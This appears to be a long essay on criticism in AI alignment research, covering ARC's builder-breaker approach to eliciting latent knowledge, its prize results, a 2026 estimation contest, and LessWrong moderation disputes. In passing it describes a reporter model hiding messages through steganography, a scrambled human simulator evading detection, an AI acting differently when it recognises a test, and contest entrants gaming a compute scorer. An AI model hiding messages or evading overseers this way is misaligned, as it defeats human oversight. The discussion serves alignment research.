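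One reason for the standard resembles Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try. A method could work up to roughly human-level AI and then fail with little warning, leaving no time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted strategies that would keep working however large models became and whatever they learned.

They also argued that aiming for the worst case makes research faster. They could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and use very simple imaginary cases, because a worst-case solution has to work in those too. They could also study failures that existing models were too weak to exhibit. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that alignment theory lacked the feedback that keeps experimenters honest. They shared much of that concern, but thought the game addressed it because both sides had to be able to make their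 claims precise on request.

When Christiano described the method to other alignment researchers earlier in 2021, one of them doubted the claim about speed. Meeting the standard requires ruling out every plausible failure, which seems to require a deep understanding of how the algorithm behaves, and no quick test provides that. Christiano answered that the quick tests would keep working until failures became hard to think of, and that this stage was a long way off. His answer supports the claim that the method rejects algorithms quickly, but leaves open how soon researchers will find one that meets the standard.

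### When to give up on an algorithm

In the same discussion, Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that seemed to work, meaning that nobody could tell a plausible story in which the AI ended up deceiving people and resisting correction. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decided that a failure story was good enough to make him stop defending an algorithm and look for another. Shah gave the example of iterated amplification, which people had pointed out early on would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one. Christiano had kept working on it for years, and the objection that eventually persuaded him seemed to Shah to be much the same one, stated more clearly and generally.

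Christiano replied that he has a low bar for calling a failure story plausible, since he treats it as plausible until somebody proves otherwise. He also said that iterated amplification had probably never been free of such stories, and that he already had one by the time he finished writing up an early version. Even so, until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He saw no clear line between changing an algorithm a lot and inventing a new one.

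Christiano applied the rule to iterated amplification much less strictly than it was stated. Under the rule, the first failure story would have disqualified the approach. It did disqualify the written version, but Christiano kept working on the general idea because he privately judged that it could be saved. People who apply the rule to somebody else's proposal are less likely to have such faith in it.

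Another commenter tried to place Christiano on a scale of five levels. A researcher at the lowest level, naive alignment, is satisfied with a story about how the scheme would work. A researcher at the second, typical-case alignment, has looked hard for failures and no longer thinks failure is the most likely outcome. The commenter put Christiano at the third, the worst-case level, where researchers keep searching until nobody can think of a plausible failure. At the fourth, "ordinary paranoia", they keep searching until nobody can think of a failure that is even logically and physically possible. The top level, security mindset, also requires a written argument that the scheme will not fail, with concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

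Christiano saw little difference between ruling out plausible failures and ruling out possible ones. He expected the best remaining failure story to become less and less believable as the work went on, and thought nobody had to decide in advance exactly where to stop. He regarded the written argument as a more distant stopping point, and expected experiments to increasingly replace theory on the way to it.

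### The early game and the late game

Christiano thinks modern cryptography began in a similar way. Its researchers told stories about how an outsider might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into formal definitions of security. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the same shift within a single line of research, where both the plans and the objections are informal in the early game and formal in the late game.

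According to Demski, the kind of objection a breaker raises shows how far a plan has come. A breaker who thinks a whole approach is doomed should look for one counterexample that rules out that approach and as many similar ones as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical complaint, the plan has survived as a sketch and deserves to be worked out properly. ARC works the same way: the builder may start with only the idea of labelling just the data that people are confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat everything anyone could build on it. The builder adds details only when the breaker gets stuck.

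One informal argument can rule out a whole family of methods before anyone has developed any of them. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that a good idea is most at risk of being wrongly rejected early in the game. ARC's safeguard is that it should always be possible to make the argument precise. If the researchers can't make a vague counterexample precise, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far. But they also say that they very rarely need to be fully precise before they feel they know who is going to win, so the safeguard is seldom used and will catch few mistakes.

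Demski prefers to think of the game as cooperative. Both players want a robust plan. The builder tries to keep good plans from being rejected, and the breaker tries to keep bad ones from being accepted. The game also doesn't have to assume the worst case. If a builder's argument needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, the breaker can point out that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, that happens about once in a thousand times, which may be too often, but with billions of coins the builder can safely ignore the possibility.

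### Solutions that the rules exclude

TurnTrout, commenting on Demski's post, thought that the game pushes researchers into a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". TurnTrout's example was a network that first learns by prediction and imitation, and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the network might learn to value the reward process instead of diamonds. TurnTrout thought this would depend on details such as which concepts the network already had when the rewards began, and that experiments could reveal a lot about those details. But people who play the game tend to conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning will not work, and start designing something complicated to avoid the objection. After several turns they may be far from any real problem, having assumed away the solutions TurnTrout considered most promising.

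Demski replied that a builder is free to make this argument or run the experiment, and that researchers can return to an abandoned idea when the others do badly. If they forget to, the fault is in how they apply the method. TurnTrout accepted the distinction and said the criticism was of the game as remembered from experience, not of an ideal version. Demski admitted a bias against experiments, because it is hard to see how to extend observations of today's systems with confidence to far more capable ones. A builder who shares that doubt has little reason to run TurnTrout's experiment, so the idea stays abandoned.

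A second commenter criticized the worst-case standard itself. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 announcement of its ELK prize results, Mark Xu wrote that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. The commenter thought this "locks out the most promising directions". Many different models nearly always fit the training data, so something about the structure of the model has to determine which one training produces. A method that must work for every possible model cannot rely on any particular structure.

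ARC had addressed versions of this point when it took questions on the report. One reader asked whether a solution had to work for more or less any architecture. ARC said approximately yes, but that a solution for transformers alone, the design behind today's language models, would still be interesting. Another person proposed rewarding the predictor for thinking in concepts that humans could recognise. ARC agreed that this structural solution might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and all developers refrained from building models that think in more alien concepts. ARC wanted a method that did not depend on their restraint, since a competitor could skip the extra requirement and get better predictions.

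This reply concerns competition between developers and does not dispute that structure could solve the problem. If real networks share some useful structure, or if developers could agree to accept a disadvantage, ARC's standard is likely to reject some proposals that would work. ARC accepted that risk in return for a method that would not depend on either assumption.

### Keeping the broken proposals

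Christiano and colleagues wrote that their best guess at a practical approach to ELK would combine many of the proposals ARC had broken. A reader who had commented on a draft asked why a combination should help. If simulating people really is easier for a network than translating for them, penalties on complexity and computing time might make matters worse.

ARC answered that developers could train many reporters in different ways and see whether any of them reported tampering, since training a reporter should take few resources compared with training the predictor. The methods seem to fail for different reasons, and a single honest reporter might be enough to alert them. ARC conceded that a penalty on complexity could plausibly do harm, as could a penalty on computing time, to a lesser extent. It also said that the kind of reasoning in the report was poorly suited to determining which methods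 would help in practice. That would take messier arguments and many experiments, some of which other researchers later ran.

A counterexample from ARC therefore ruled out a proposal as a complete solution but showed little about its value as a partial one. This makes the rejections less damaging than final verdicts would be. But ARC's "plan A" was to find a complete solution, and after a proposal was broken, it could be a long time before anyone developed it further.

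### What ARC expected and where it stands

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards solving ELK or clearly understanding why it was hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution existed at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the outlook, at 25%. Commenting on the prize results after about nine months of work on ELK, Xu thought they were on track. They had mostly ruled out a simple trick and had not found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at "maybe 1/3rd".

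ARC did not find one and moved on to a different question. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. The predictor's forecasts for these situations follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form an image of a diamond and several cameras show it consistently from different angles. Researchers would look for an explanation of that pattern in the predictor's workings. When the diamond appears on camera in a new situation, they could then ask whether it appears for the normal reason or a different one. A different reason might mean tampering, which people could detect without translating all of the predictor's concepts into their own.

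That plan needs a way to explain what happens inside a network, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on such explanations since. ARC's blog has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, with formal verification, which proves that a program behaves as intended. In a 2025 update on the blog, a researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest since the internship.

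Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He now wants to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training objective from those predictions. Much of the technical work concerns mechanistic estimation, predicting the result of a computation by analysing how it works instead of running it many times and counting. ARC held a contest on it in 2026. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one end of a table, a physicist can usually work out why, and the calculation will roughly agree with the simulation. Nobody can do the same for a large language model. Christiano can test how many random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves, but he cannot predict the number by analysing the network.

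Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That estimate has a deadline and concerns a different goal from Xu's one in three, so comparing the two would not show how far ARC's hopes have fallen. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that more conventional alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents the work as a backup in case they do.

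The change of direction could be evidence for or against the builder-breaker method. Years of counterexamples may have led ARC to reject superficial fixes and work on what Christiano now considers the root problem, that nobody understands why networks work. Or the worst-case standard may have kept a talented group from developing partial methods that would have been useful sooner. Christiano says that in 2016 he focused too much on inventing new methods and underrated scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work.

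ARC conjectures that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best method based on running the program and observing the results. One counterexample would refute this, just as one was enough to defeat a proposal for ELK. But researchers can often check a mechanistic estimate by running the computation, so they have less need to argue about whether a story about a future AI is plausible. If ARC's bet is a bad one, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

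## What proposal contests show

In January and February 2022, ARC opened its builder-breaker game to the public. Anyone could propose a way to solve ELK, and ARC's researchers would try to break it. ARC paid for the proposals that were hardest to break. Unlike forum arguments, contests like this produce figures, because the organisers know how many proposals they received, how many they rejected and what rule they applied.

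### Paying for ideas that fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed the counterexamples that had defeated earlier proposals. A new proposal won a prize if it could handle all of them, even if ARC then found another way to break it. ARC would pay at least $5,000 for a proposal that forced the breaker to specify something new about the test case. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered before that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also earn money for a new counterexample or for clarifying the problem.

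The list was a set of pessimistic assumptions, and a proposal had to work even if all of them were true together. One was that simulating a human might take far less computation than translating honestly for one. Another was that a thief might replace the cameras and controls with a simulation so convincing that nothing people did afterwards would reveal it. Entrants could argue that some of the assumptions were impossible or contradicted one another. ARC also told them that its breaker usually attacked a proposal by supposing that training had produced a model that gave whatever answers would score well on what the entrant proposed to measure.

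According to its announcement of the results, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won $50,000, so apparently no proposal was both new to ARC and sufficiently promising or hard to break.

About 16% of the proposals won a prize, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many were good. People could submit several proposals but receive only one prize, so some that met the standard may have won nothing. The standard also rose during the contest. When ARC received several similar proposals, it could post the idea with a counterexample that every later entry had to address, so an idea good enough to win in January could lose in February. ARC warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

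### From an honourable mention to a prize

One family of proposals shows how the rule worked. It started from two situations with identical camera footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator gives different ones, so some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.

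ARC already had a counterexample to this type of proposal. A reporter could treat the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and use it to pick any world that fitted the footage. Its answers would vary a great deal without revealing where the diamond was. The best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI do a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations. Random answers should not help much if the second AI has too little computing power to work out which internal state produced them.

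But the reporter could help the second AI by hiding messages in innocent-looking answers, a technique called steganography. It could encode a message in its choice of wording. It could also answer questions on which people had no firm opinion according to a code, regardless of the truth. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available. The counterexample needed no further assumption about the world, so proposals it defeated received only an honourable mention.

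Stronger versions closed these channels. Some entrants removed everything from the answers except their meaning, or allowed only questions with a few possible answers. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not generate each one independently. The reporter could then pass a hidden message only by encoding it in a coherent account of the whole scene.

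ARC replied that a coherent account could still leave the reporter free to choose some of its answers. For example, it could give any answer about the dark side of the moon without contradicting its answers about the vault. An entrant could exclude irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many facts about the vault undecided, including whether tampering has occurred. The reporter might encode its message in its answers about those facts. ARC did not know whether this would always be practical. It had to assume that it sometimes would be, which it counted as "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption", and it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to do so.

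So a proposal could move from an honourable mention to a prize even though ARC had broken both versions. The contest therefore recorded progress that a group would have missed if it dropped every idea at the first counterexample. The contest is weaker evidence that criticism led people to repair their ideas, because ARC arranged the proposals in this order afterwards. Some entrants may have guarded against steganography before anyone objected.

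One person who won $10,000 with a proposal in this family later wrote that it also got past the harder counterexample, except perhaps for some form of steganography. The same person was unsure whether the method was promising in practice. The contest tested only whether a proposal could get past a breaker's list of counterexamples, not whether it was worth building.

### How strong the counterexamples were

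ARC was unsure about some of its own objections. In one group of proposals, another AI would compress the predictor's internal state, keeping enough information to answer questions but too little to reconstruct what the camera would show. Proposers hoped that a reporter working from this summary could still be honest but could no longer predict what a person would believe. ARC answered that the most efficient summary might itself be built by simulating a human. The most straightforward way to do that would involve listing every possible world, and ARC was not sure that any computationally practical way existed. It conceded that the approach did seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. In practice, it expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others.

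The worst-case standard mattered a great deal, as an exchange in the comments on the results shows. Several entrants proposed recognising a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. ARC's counterexample was a simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could detect the resemblance. As an extreme illustration, ARC cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. A commenter pointed out how much storage and computing time this requires. By one published estimate, a scrambled version of AES, the encryption standard that came out of NIST's contest, would occupy 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to run once.

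ARC's side replied that scrambling multiplies the computation required by a fixed factor. If honest translation can take arbitrarily more computation than simulation, even a scrambled simulator will sometimes take less than honest translation. The commenter accepted that this was enough for a counterexample under the contest's rules, but disagreed with ARC's side about whether the proposal would fail in practice, expecting that people would be able to see through the scrambling.

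### Judging mistakes

ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes". It did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time.

Some of the difficulty came from the rule, which required judges to decide whether a counterexample was new. Several proposals would have penalised a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations. ARC could defeat these with a counterexample that was technically different from one in its original report but had the same structure. ARC thought it unclear whether such proposals deserved a prize, but it seldom had to decide, because most of them had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat.

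The comments also document a misreading. One entrant had proposed training a model to work in the opposite direction from a normal reporter, taking a question and its answer and generating the activations the predictor would have if that answer were true. To answer a new question, people would try each possible answer and choose the one that best accounted for the predictor's actual activations, allowing for how likely each answer was to begin with. The entrant expected training to favour an honest model because it could go straight from the word "diamond" to a representation of a diamond, while a dishonest one would have to work out all the situations in which a person would say "diamond".

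ARC had grouped this proposal with those that steganography could defeat. The entrant objected that the method did not reward answers for carrying extra information, so it gave the model no incentive to hide any. An ARC researcher asked for more detail, criticised a version the entrant had not intended, and then realised he had been looking at another of the entrant's submissions throughout. He agreed that the correct submission seemed more promising than the versions steganography could defeat. He then sketched another way it might fail, but said the sketch was not yet a formal description and that he would think about it more.

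According to the entrant, the proposal had received an honourable mention. If breaking it took a new counterexample, it should have qualified for a prize. The mistake was discovered only because the entrant kept arguing in public, and other entrants may have accepted mistaken verdicts without objecting. One known case isn't enough to estimate how often the judges were wrong. But it happened under better conditions than most forum posts get, since ARC had invited people to ask "dumb" questions, offered feedback on rough outlines, and was paying people to explain their ideas carefully.

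It is even harder to find out what the losing proposals might have become. ARC did not publish all of them, though it encouraged people to post their own. Some useful ideas had little chance under the rules. One commenter asked about putting a lava lamp and a clock in view of the camera, so that a looped recording would be easier to spot. This might well catch an ordinary thief, but ARC had already ruled out relying on better sensors.

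### Many entries, few approaches

ARC was pleased by the number and quality of the proposals, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Its announcement described the main families, which included about 90% of the proposals, and what made each family fail.

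In a model of how criticism selects ideas, the number of separate approaches matters more than the number of proposals, and it was much smaller than 197. If a dozen people submit the same idea, wrongly rejecting one submission does little harm, because the others may explain the idea better, but one mistaken counterexample to the idea can eliminate all twelve.

Perhaps there are only a few natural approaches to ELK, and ARC had already found most of them. But the entrants had also all started from the same report, with its vault example, two reporters and list of failures. ARC had told them that it doubted better training data would be enough and that it would hold data-based proposals to a higher standard. That advice probably kept people from repeating known mistakes, but it may also have steered them towards ARC's own ideas. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give the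 problem to people who had not read the report.

ARC wanted the contest to produce new ideas and to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It said in advance that it would also reward ideas it already had. Someone who independently reinvented one of ARC's proposals and saw why it failed had learned how to propose ideas and find their flaws.

### Who enters

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, had trouble attracting entries. It ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and aimed to encourage better work on alignment in general. The first four columns below come from LessWrong's page on the prize, and the last is the money paid out divided by the number of entries.

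| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid out | Paid out per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The page gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

Entries fell by three quarters while the payout per entry rose fivefold. Potential entrants could not know how few others would enter, but the decline did not come from shrinking rewards. The organisers identified two bottlenecks: the prize lacked prestige, and running it took a lot of their time. They did not list harsh judging, although organisers are not well placed to know why strangers stay away. In the last round, 40% of the ten entries won, against 15% in the first. Weaker entrants may have dropped out, as economists' models of self-selection would predict, or the judges may have become more generous.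 With so few entries, the rise could also be chance.

Of the AI Alignment Prize's 99 entries, 17 won (17%), almost the same share as in ELK. So the chance of winning does not explain why ELK drew twice as many entries in about six weeks as the prize did in all four rounds. ELK offered more money, but it also gave people a precise problem and a long report full of worked examples. The contests differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. It does show that a severe, openly announced standard need not keep people away when the task is clear and the organisers pay for good attempts.

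Neither contest provides much evidence about whether criticism deters people from posting ideas on a forum, where authors risk the same criticism with no prospect of a prize. People who expected ARC to refute their ideas had little reason to submit them, and the figures don't count those who stayed out. The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23, which offered prizes for work on open alignment problems, have the same limitation.

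In 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, held a contest that paid critics instead of proposers. Paying for criticism should bring out objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves. But most of the contest's potential targets were established ideas and institutions, which can survive mistaken criticism more easily than a week-old sketch can. If a similar contest targeted new alignment proposals, and any convincing objection could end one, it would lengthen a series of critics that may already be too long. ARC's offer of money for new counterexamples was safer in this respect, because its researchers checked each one before using it against other entries.

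### A score instead of a breaker

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a neural network and estimate its average output over random inputs. Nobody had to imagine how a method might fail. The networks are small and have random weights, so they have not learned anything. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC's long-term purpose is to find out whether a highly intelligent AI would undermine human control in unusual situations. Testing the AI on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because it might recognise that it is being tested. A method that analyses the weights might do better, and random networks are a first step towards one.

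The contest platform AIcrowd ran every program on the same kind of network and compared its estimates with an average over a very large number of sample runs. As first published, the score for each network was

mean squared error × max(0.5, C/B),

where C is the computation the program used and B is its budget. Lower scores are better. A program that used half its budget would halve its score, and using even less would bring no further benefit. An entrant with an odd idea did not have to persuade anyone that it would work, since the grader would measure how well it did.

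The best methods in the contest's first phase tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, although ARC had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic and to avoid sampling entirely. In a contest like the ELK prize, entrants would have had to argue for sampling before judges who expected it to lose, and ARC might have taken longer to learn how well it performed.

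ARC's own mechanistic methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The organisers changed the networks from 256 units wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase to 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep in the second, to help methods that carry statistical summaries of the activations from one layer to the next. This gave a young approach more favourable conditions without hiding its results in harsher ones. Another win for sampling would also count more heavily against ARC's expectation, since its approach should do better on wide networks. The second phase closed on October 17, and the winners were due on November 15.

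Replacing a human judge with a score kept the contest adversarial, because entrants could exploit flaws in the score. ARC had warned from the start that people could cheat the tool that counted computation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner reported that a rival program used exactly the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones. This seemed very unlikely to be chance, and marius_binner asked whether the rules allowed programs to be fitted to the public networks. AIcrowd planned to use new networks that no entrant had seen for the final ranking. In the second phase, it also banned any computation outside the counting tool and listed forbidden techniques, warning that the list was not exhaustive.

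That list resembles ARC's growing list of ELK counterexamples, but it contains ways to break the test, and closing a loophole mostly doesn't harm honest methods. Scoring mistakes are also easier to correct. When the first phase opened, AIcrowd promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to re-evaluate earlier submissions if feedback led to major changes. To correct their scoring, the ELK judges would have had to read the proposals again.

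### A separate prize for ideas

A program might win the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest on score through carefully tuned constants that teach ARC nothing about larger networks. ARC therefore set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improved its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave the choice to its discretion and favour mechanistic methods. Entrants could use language models as much as they liked, but had to say which explanations they had not checked. ARC might skip a submission if it noticed dubious claims stated without hedging.

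ARC said it would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring programs and look for the new mechanistic idea that had improved performance most. This guards against ideas that only sound good. But an original method that is still inaccurate may never rank near the top, so judging ideas by early scores can wrongly eliminate good ones, much as early criticism can. The risk was greatest in the first phase, when sampling methods had the advantage.

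ARC had to rely on its own judgement for this prize partly because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In separate research, it had been looking for a property that a computer could check instead. It already conjectured that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling. A stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic method can always beat sampling by a margin equivalent to a logarithmic speedup. If that were true, researchers might find mechanistic methods by having AI systems search for any method that beat sampling by this margin.

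In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproved one formal version of the stronger conjecture and made the main version very likely false. ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to release a paper. The researchers checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and concluded that it revealed a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. They mostly abandoned the line of research but kept the mechanistic methods they had found for particular problems.

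Hilton and colleagues regard the person-year they spent on the conjecture as a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. An earlier counterexample would have saved ARC much of that year, and ARC could have checked it in Lean, so there would have been little risk of dropping a true conjecture. The researchers still had to judge what the counterexample implied for the rest of ARC's programme. They became only slightly less confident in the weaker conjecture, which it does not refute.

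## What forum users and moderators report

Contest figures leave out people who decided not to enter, but some people who hold back from taking part in a forum will explain why if asked. In 2019 Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, asked what discouraged people from participating in the two sites.

### Alignment researchers who hold back

Rohin Shah answered that most of the audience shared assumptions about AI safety that Shah did not. Shah first called these assumptions the MIRI viewpoint, but thought the label not quite right and switched to "viewpoint X". People who held it had a security mindset and tended to focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them. They expected any idea to connect, through a series of logical steps, to a full solution to AI safety, and they cared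 more about precision than about robustness to errors.

Shah saw this viewpoint in the votes, the posts and the replies. Shah thought that all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum, apart from newsletters and one retrospective, came from it, and could hardly remember a comment that did not. Shah had also written a long series of posts on how AI might learn human values. The first two chapters were meant to prepare readers who held viewpoint X for the third, which contained the view Shah wanted to get across. The third chapter got fewer upvotes. The usual loss of readers over a long series cannot fully explain this, because some posts in the first chapter also scored lower than the posts around them.

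If Shah was right, critics on the two sites shared the kind of bias that adding more critics cannot correct.

Shah also found that comments took too much effort. Shah and TurnTrout had moved a discussion of impact measures, which penalise an AI for side effects, to private messages. Shah guessed that they reached a shared understanding about five times as fast there, mostly because replies were quick. Shah felt expected to justify every point in a public comment, but in a chat they only had to explain the points they disagreed on. Newcomers could not follow the chat, though Shah later posted a summary.

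Shah thought a critical comment from someone who insisted on precision was fairly likely to be useless, but would still feel obliged to reply to it. Another participant advised ignoring such comments. Shah agreed but said this was hard in practice.

The main thing that put Shah off was the lack of people with similar views, which politer comments would not have changed. Nobody in this account was rude. Shah also planned to keep posting, so the account records reluctance but not a lost idea. Shah reported second-hand that some machine-learning researchers who cared about safety had looked at viewpoint X and decided not to engage with it at all. Their ideas were not necessarily lost either, because a researcher who avoids a forum may develop an idea well somewhere else. Shah, for example, discussed alignment with like-minded colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley.

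### Criticism of whole research agendas

In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that the AI safety field was making almost no progress on the problems he considered lethal. A month later Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, reviewed several current research proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). Soares expected a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment extends much less well. Many of the properties that had kept the system safe would then break. He wanted to show that researchers were neglecting this problem, and he also listed some work he thought had promise.

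ELK was one of the targets of Soares's criticism. Christiano replied that the objection was too vague to help him understand why Soares thought ELK was hard, but that it would not be crazy for Soares to find ARC's hopes of solving ELK too vague to be worth engaging with. Nobody can enforce the builder-breaker rules in a dispute between two research groups, and each side may end up ignoring the other.

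That April, before either critique appeared, Adam Shimi (2022) defended insufficient ideas in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. Shimi, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, would not have bet on any current alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. Shimi argued that research advances when researchers correct and adapt many inadequate ideas, often keeping only a small piece of each, and rarely through one clearly correct insight. For example, Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the sun did not at first predict observations as well as the older Ptolemaic system. Chemists worked out the basic formulas of molecules by combining several approaches, each only partly right.

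These ideas all eventually led somewhere. They show that scientists would have lost a lot by dropping everything that looked inadequate, but they do not show how many hopeless ideas scientists had to tolerate to keep the good ones. Shimi and Soares disagreed less than their titles suggest. Neither thought the existing proposals were enough, but they differed over what an inadequate proposal is good for. Another forum author, answering a similar objection, suspected that part of the trouble was communication, because readers often could not tell whether a researcher was claiming an insight that might solve alignment or only describing the best direction they had found so far. A critic who wrongly assumes the bolder claim will reject the idea for not meeting it.

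In a separate exchange, Shimi said it was harder to listen to Yudkowsky with an open mind when he wrote things like "everyone working on alignment is faking it" without much detail. An author can't tell from such a remark what to fix. But Shimi kept working in the field, and no researcher in these exchanges dropped an agenda because of them.

### Authors and their harshest commenters

Much more of the testimony concerns LessWrong as a whole, where alignment is one of many subjects. In *Killing Socrates*, Duncan Sabien (2023) argued that harsh commenters were driving authors away. In Sabien's retelling, Socrates could win any argument because he only attacked and never defended a position of his own. Asking for a definition took him almost no effort, while the other person had to do all the work of explaining.

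Sabien thinks a community needs one or two people like this, because they point out when a popular idea is empty. The harm comes when many members imitate them. The authors who are most sensitive, or least attached to the site, leave first. Critics then make up a larger share of those who remain, posting becomes less rewarding, and more authors leave. Many of the ideas under attack were just undeveloped, and Sabien would rather commenters helped develop them.

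The essay's main evidence is a passage by Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator. Some commenters had proposed being even harsher to authors to get better work from them. Vaniver asked authors what would make them write more, and they said harsh comments were a large drawback of posting. Former authors complained most often about a person who wrote no posts himself. In the passage, Vaniver does not say how many authors he asked or how he chose them.

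One first-time poster on LessWrong said they had co-founded a summer programme linked to the site's community and quit after two years, worn down by people who criticised without helping. They then built another summer programme with people from outside the community, who respected the work and helped with it. The writer admitted to simplifying the story and to having been far from a perfect director both times. This is only one case, but it is first-hand and compares two similar projects under different kinds of criticism.

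Other readers had not noticed a problem. One said that most criticism on the site was civil and at least partly helpful. Another, who had written several posts that attracted a lot of attention, could not recall being treated this way and concluded that it was probably fairly rare. A third defended the critics as a "red team" that removes weak claims, and thought the burden should fall on authors because their posts were too long and not edited down enough.

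Critics can hold back too. One reader had often said nothing about flawed posts because silence seemed more polite, and decided after reading the essay to speak up more. Another remembered growing up under socialism, when officials welcomed only "constructive criticism", which in practice meant that nobody could complain without first designing a complete alternative that the authorities approved. A forum that required a solution with every objection would lose objections from people who can see a flaw but do not know how to fix it.

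### The ban on Said Achmiz

LessWrong had already tried giving authors more control. In *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, Oliver Habryka (2018), who runs the site, announced that authors with enough karma, the points users earn from votes, could delete comments on their own posts and ban particular people from commenting there. He wanted the site's best authors to feel safe posting. Yudkowsky was happy to republish his writing on LessWrong only if he could delete comments, which Habryka called a big consideration. Yudkowsky's condition is unusually clear evidence that a prominent alignment author cared about control over comments, but it does not show that criticism had stopped him from having or publishing ideas.

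Wei Dai, who had asked in 2019 what kept people from posting, later objected to these tools. Dai argued that they require authors to judge their critics when the authors are most likely to be biased, and tempt them to silence the most effective critics. Dai had more or less decided never to use them.

In August 2025 Habryka went further and banned the commenter Said Achmiz from the whole site for three years. Habryka (2025) reports in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that more than half the people he asked about LessWrong's culture gave one of two descriptions. Some valued it as a place that forces people to get their arguments together. Others found it unrewarding because they worked hard on a post, only for commenters to tear apart some minor point and imply that the author was stupid. When he asked how they had formed either impression, a comment by Achmiz was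 often involved.

Habryka thinks both descriptions are accurate and fears two extremes. At the "sneer" extreme, people tear things down without saying exactly what is wrong, so each reader can supply a reason. At the "LinkedIn" extreme, people protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything negative. He credits Achmiz with helping to keep the site away from the LinkedIn extreme, but worried more about the sneer extreme.

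The moderators had spent years trying to avoid a ban. Habryka put about 100 hours into the problem almost every year. Four of the threads he lists, the first from about 2018, total roughly 192,000 words. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, wrote in 2023 that most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and that his first couple of comments on a post tended to be worthwhile. The harm came from long exchanges on certain subjects. Arnold limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka thought Achmiz behaved better for a few months afterwards, then went back to criticising authors for using their moderation tools.

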